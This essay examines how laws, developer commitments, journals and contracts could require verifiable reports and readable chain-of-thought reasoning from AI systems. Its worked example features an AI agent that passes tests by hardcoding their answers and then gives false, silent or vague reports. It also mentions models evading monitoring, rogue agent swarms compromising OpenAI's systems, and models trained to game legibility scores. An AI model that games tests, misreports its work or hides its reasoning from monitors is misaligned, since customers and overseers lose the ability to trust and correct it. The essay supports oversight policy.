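A laboratory that distrusts a report can ask for the log and repeat the experiment. A regulator, journal or customer deals with many reports from people it may never meet, so it has to specify what a report must contain and how someone will check it. A requirement such as "The system must be transparent" is too vague, because a supplier and a critic could read the same report and disagree about whether it complied.

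### What a rule can demand

| Demand | Who could verify it | How a company could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| A readable explanation of each decision | The person affected can judge whether it is readable, but only someone who can rerun the decision can test whether it is true | Write a clear letter that leaves out the deciding factor |
| Keeping or disclosing chains of thought | An auditor with access to the original files | Keep millions of pages that nobody reads, or use a model that leaves them nearly empty |
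| Published legibility and monitorability scores | An outside tester with the raw text | Choose the tasks, grader and settings that give the best score |
| A limit on how far the scores may fall | The same tester, if the tests stay the same | Change the test, or compare each model only with the last one |
| A person who answers for the report | Anyone can check that there is a name, but not that the person read the report | Have someone sign without reading |

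Suppose a bank refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's income was too low, when the real reason was the applicant's postcode. The applicant can understand the letter but has no way to find the error. An auditor could find it by resubmitting the application with only the postcode changed. A rule about explanations therefore needs to give someone the right to rerun decisions with changed inputs.

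A requirement to keep chains of thought is easier to verify, and it puts little pressure on the model to make them look good. Requiring publication is riskier, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, declined to recommend it in the issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) because developers might then sanitise the text. Giving auditors confidential access avoids most of this problem, but the rule has to specify the raw text rather than summaries. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

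Outsiders can recalculate some scores. For example, Emmons and colleagues published a grading prompt that any capable model can use to score a chain of thought for legibility and completeness. Two testers will get comparable results only if they use the same tasks, grader and reasoning effort, so the reporting requirement should specify all three.

A limit on decline also needs a fixed starting point. If a rule lets each new model score 5% lower than the last, a score of 0.80 can fall to 0.48 in ten releases without anyone breaking the rule. A better monitor can also raise the score while the text gets worse, so testers should keep running the old monitor alongside the new one.

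Naming a responsible person is easy, but that person may not have time to read the reports. Someone who signs 200 reports in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam also struggles to engage with the model's explanations throughout the day.

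Liability can give the signer's employer a reason to allow more time. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove intent. But it would apply only after serious harm, so it would do little about a misleading report on a date function.

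### What the laws require

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring readable explanations. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision that relies on such a system have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

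Neither article regulates the language a system reasons in. A company could use a model that reasons entirely in activations, as long as it could explain the output in some other way.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their suppliers to keep these logs for at least six months. The Stack mentions this duty and suggests that Astra's reduced monitorability could be an obstacle for European customers. But a log can list every input, output and action without including any reasoning.

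Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use it before the postponed duties apply.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, a company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) lists the report's contents, including evaluations, safety measures, external evaluators' reports, and five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant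 evaluation.

The code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but it does not require a monitorability score or reasoning in human language. TNW also overstates the code's effect by presenting it as turning the 2025 request by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues for monitorability reports into an official filing. The five samples are useful, but they are few. If one in ten outputs in an evaluation were misleading, five random samples would include none of them 59% of the time.

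California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's usual 15 days.

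Both laws require documents about a model but contain nothing about the language the model reasons in. A developer could publish every required document on time even if nobody could read the model's reasoning.

SB 53 could still help, because California can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. If a company wrote a legibility test into its framework, the state could enforce it. The threat of penalties also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such a test out.

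Newer proposals focus on audits. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, California enacted a law on 9 September 2026 with rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. A House bill from July would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A security audit can be thorough without testing whether people can follow the model's reasoning, so the auditors' instructions would have to require that test.

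In mid-September, Senate negotiators were discussing a measure that would require AI companies to take reasonable precautions and let the commerce secretary send government auditors to check. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" and reported that the measure was unlikely to become law (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The measure might also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the Senate in a letter to make independent audits mandatory and preserve the states' right to go further (ARI, 2026).

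### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made several promises about its models' reasoning, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

In their article on how well models can control their chains of thought, Korbak, Carroll and Baker announced that OpenAI would report this ability alongside monitorability for future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anyone can open a model's system card to check whether OpenAI has done so. The card for Astra contains both measurements, even though they reflect badly on the model.

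The same article repeats OpenAI's commitment not to put direct optimisation pressure on chains of thought. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is keeping this commitment without access to the training process. A company can also break such a commitment by accident, as Anthropic did.

The promise about monitoring is even harder to check. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises not to let monitoring decline further "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models stay aligned in unfamiliar situations. The promise includes no number or test, and OpenAI decides whether any new evidence of alignment is good enough. Under the card, monitoring can also rely on other methods, such as reading activations, so OpenAI could keep its promise with a model that writes no readable reasoning. OpenAI said in September that it would share more about its approach in the coming months.

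To make the promise checkable, OpenAI could publish the score below which it would stop, the tests and monitor it would use, and the name of an outside body that would repeat the measurement. It would also have to say what it would do if the score fell below that level, because refusing to release the model, restricting it to certain tasks and returning to an earlier version would have very different effects.

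Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes how outsiders could verify part of this without seeing a company's designs. The company would calculate the opaque serial depth of its models, meaning how much reasoning each can do without writing anything readable. Outside evaluators would confirm the figures by interviewing employees, who could tell them in confidence if the figures were false. The company would publish its method and apply it to openly available models, so that others could see whether it gave sensible results.

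Redwood Research's proposal would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company can more easily abandon a hard-to-monitor design before it has built a product around it. Outside experts would also see the unredacted results of monitorability tests, run their own tests, and report publicly, perhaps every six months.

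The proposal's weak point is that it relies on employees' testimony. An interviewer may not know what to ask, and an employee may know only part of the design. Still, the proposal would be much harder to satisfy with a carefully worded statement than OpenAI's current promise.

Some of the strongest calls for outside enforcement come from people at OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety commitments to become widely mandated conditions for continuing development, and says auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, called for shared bounds on monitorability to avoid a race to the bottom.

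At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, made a more modest request, urging the government and companies to tell the public more about models' capabilities, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stresses that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because companies could stop feeling bound. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

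Disclosure helps more when the investigator can choose what to examine. Kokotajlo told the senators that several swarms of agents had gone rogue, that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, and that METR was allowed to investigate only one incident. A company that chooses the incident, the documents and the length of the visit can be honest about all of them and still leave the public with a misleading picture.

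### What scientific publishers ask of authors

Science has its own reporting rules, and most of them make a person responsible for the text. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers. It holds only the human authors responsible for correctness and accurate references.

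The declaration also suggests that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in results that AI tools produced. This would be its most useful recommendation for someone trying to understand the Riemann proof. An editor could check compliance by asking the author to explain a step without the AI system's help. If the rule required only a description under a human name, the author could paste in a model's summary. Signing the declaration doesn't bind a company or journal to follow any of its recommendations.

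Most publishers' policies are less demanding. Springer Nature does not accept AI systems as authors and wants authors to document their use in the methods section, but exempts AI-assisted copy editing. For its 2026 meeting, the machine learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose any significant use of language models, and could reject a paper without review if they did not. arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, asks authors to report significant use of such tools and holds them responsible for everything in the paper, however they produced it.

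A disclosure can satisfy rules like these without helping the reader. "We used an AI assistant in preparing this manuscript" could mean that a model corrected the punctuation or that it wrote the proof. Journals also can't reliably detect undisclosed AI use.

A rule about faults that anyone can see is easier to enforce. arXiv announced in May 2026 that authors could face a one-year ban if their paper contained clear evidence that nobody had checked AI-written text, such as references to papers that don't exist. An editor can look up a reference in a minute. But an author who checks the references can still overlook a missing experiment.

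Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich and a member of the Leiden working group, went much further in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025). AI models found and formulated the proof, and another model drafted much of the paper. Schmitt labelled each paragraph as human-written or AI-written and published the prompts and conversation logs, so readers can check at least some of the labels against the logs.

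The labels are most useful for deciding where to look first. They don't show whether a paragraph is correct, and they would be hard to apply if an author rewrote half of a model's sentence. Adding who checked each paragraph and how would help readers decide what to trust, because "AI-written, checked in Lean" is a better reason for confidence than "human-written" alone.

### Would a readability rule help?

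The first reason for a rule is that competition could lead companies to give up readable reasoning. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo point out that AI that doesn't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. If it cost 10% less, a company that switched to it could charge less than its rivals, which would give them a reason to switch too. Once all of them had switched, none would have an advantage over the others, and all would have lost a way to catch misbehaviour. Each might have preferred to keep readable reasoning if it could have trusted the others to do the same.

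There is real pressure to move away from written reasoning, since writing out a chain of thought is slower and more expensive than reasoning internally, as Eadicicco reports. Some of the experts in Fortune's article worried less about Astra's design than about other companies copying and extending it. When a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, how far AI was from communicating in ways people can't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months" (Liu). There is also no good replacement for readable reasoning yet. Hobbhahn called training other models to translate such language "a very brittle solution".

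One objection is that a rule could cost too much. Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the cost to developers of preserving readable reasoning, weighed against the benefit to society. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement may be enough. If it is large, companies will have strong reasons to cheat, and governments may need international agreements with serious verification. Nobody has published a good estimate of the tax for a leading model. One of the report's co-authors wrote in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that preserving readable reasoning was probably still worth attempting, but that the risk of policy backfiring seemed real.

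A badly designed rule could also reward tidy but false accounts, like those of policy C in the earlier example. If a company may release a model only when its chains of thought score 3 out of 4 for legibility, the easiest way to comply is to train the model to produce chains of thought that score 3. The Frontier Model Forum's brief advises developers, in most cases, to avoid making chains of thought "look nice".

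These objections apply more to rules that set a style for chains of thought than to rules in general. Regulators could require a company to keep the original chains of thought, let outsiders measure their monitorability, and publish any decline, without rewarding a model for writing them tidily. They could set stricter standards for the final report, because its readers can compare it with the work. If monitorability fell too far, the company would have to limit what the model could do until it had other evidence that the model was safe. The company would still be tempted to train the model to score well, so auditors would need to inspect the training as well as the text.

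This approach wouldn't remove the competitive pressure unless it applied to all the leading companies. But it would show governments how quickly readable reasoning was disappearing and what companies would have to give up to keep it, which governments need to know before imposing a stricter limit.

### A model clause

A customer can set a reporting requirement without waiting for legislation. They could put the following clause in a contract for work by an AI system and fill in the brackets.

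1. With each piece of work, the supplier provides a report of what the system did, what it checked, what failed, and anything else the system or supplier knows that would change the customer's decision.
2. A person with [stated skills] who reads only the report can correctly answer [the customer's questions].
3. The supplier keeps the original chain of thought, messages, commands and outputs for [12] months, where the system can't alter them, and states whether any are missing or empty.
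4. A reviewer chosen by the customer selects reports at random, compares them with the records and the work, and reruns the step that decides the result.
5. A report fails if the reviewer finds something that it left out or misstated and that would have changed the customer's decision. The supplier does not use these findings to train the chain of thought.
6. A named person answers for each report and can explain it to the customer.

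For the broken date function, the customer might ask, "Does the function work for dates outside the tests?" The table applies the clause to the four earlier accounts and to a new one that relies on a vague warning.

| Report | The reader's likely answer | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "I made the five tests pass by returning their expected answers. Other dates still fail." | No | The report is right | Passes, though the customer should reject the code |
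| False: "I corrected the handling of months. All five tests pass." | Yes | A sixth date fails | Fails items 1, 2 and 5 |
| Shorthand: "5x exp pinned at entry, grn, gen still dead" | Can't tell | The report is right, but the reader couldn't use it | Fails item 2 |
| Silent: "I edited the date function. All five tests pass." | Probably yes | The code contains the five answers | Fails items 1, 2 and 5 |
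| Vague: "All five tests pass. Some dates may not convert correctly." | Can't tell | The agent's notes say that other dates still fail | Fails items 1, 2 and 5 |

The vague report is the most likely to spread under a weak rule, because every supplier could add the same warning to every report and it would nearly always be true. The report fails the clause here because the agent had more information than it reported. If the agent had never tried another date, "I did not test any other dates" would be a good answer, and the customer would know what to do next.

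Item 2 needs human readers, because an AI grader might understand the shorthand. Item 3 matters less here than it may in other cases, since the five answers are in the code even if the agent's notes are empty. If an agent silently chose a poor method and left no notes, the records might contain nothing suspicious. The reviewer would then have to give the same task to a different system or a person and compare the results.

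The number of reports to review depends on how rare a failure the customer needs to catch. If one report in ten is misleading, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one in 1,000 is misleading, the chance is about 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a supplier's frequent failures, but a customer should check every high-stakes report individually.

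The clause doesn't require the agent to explain why it took the shortcut, because the reviewer would have no reliable way to check the explanation and a supplier could easily provide a plausible one. The customer also can't verify from outside that the supplier kept the findings out of training, as item 5 requires. An auditor with access to the training process would have to check that.
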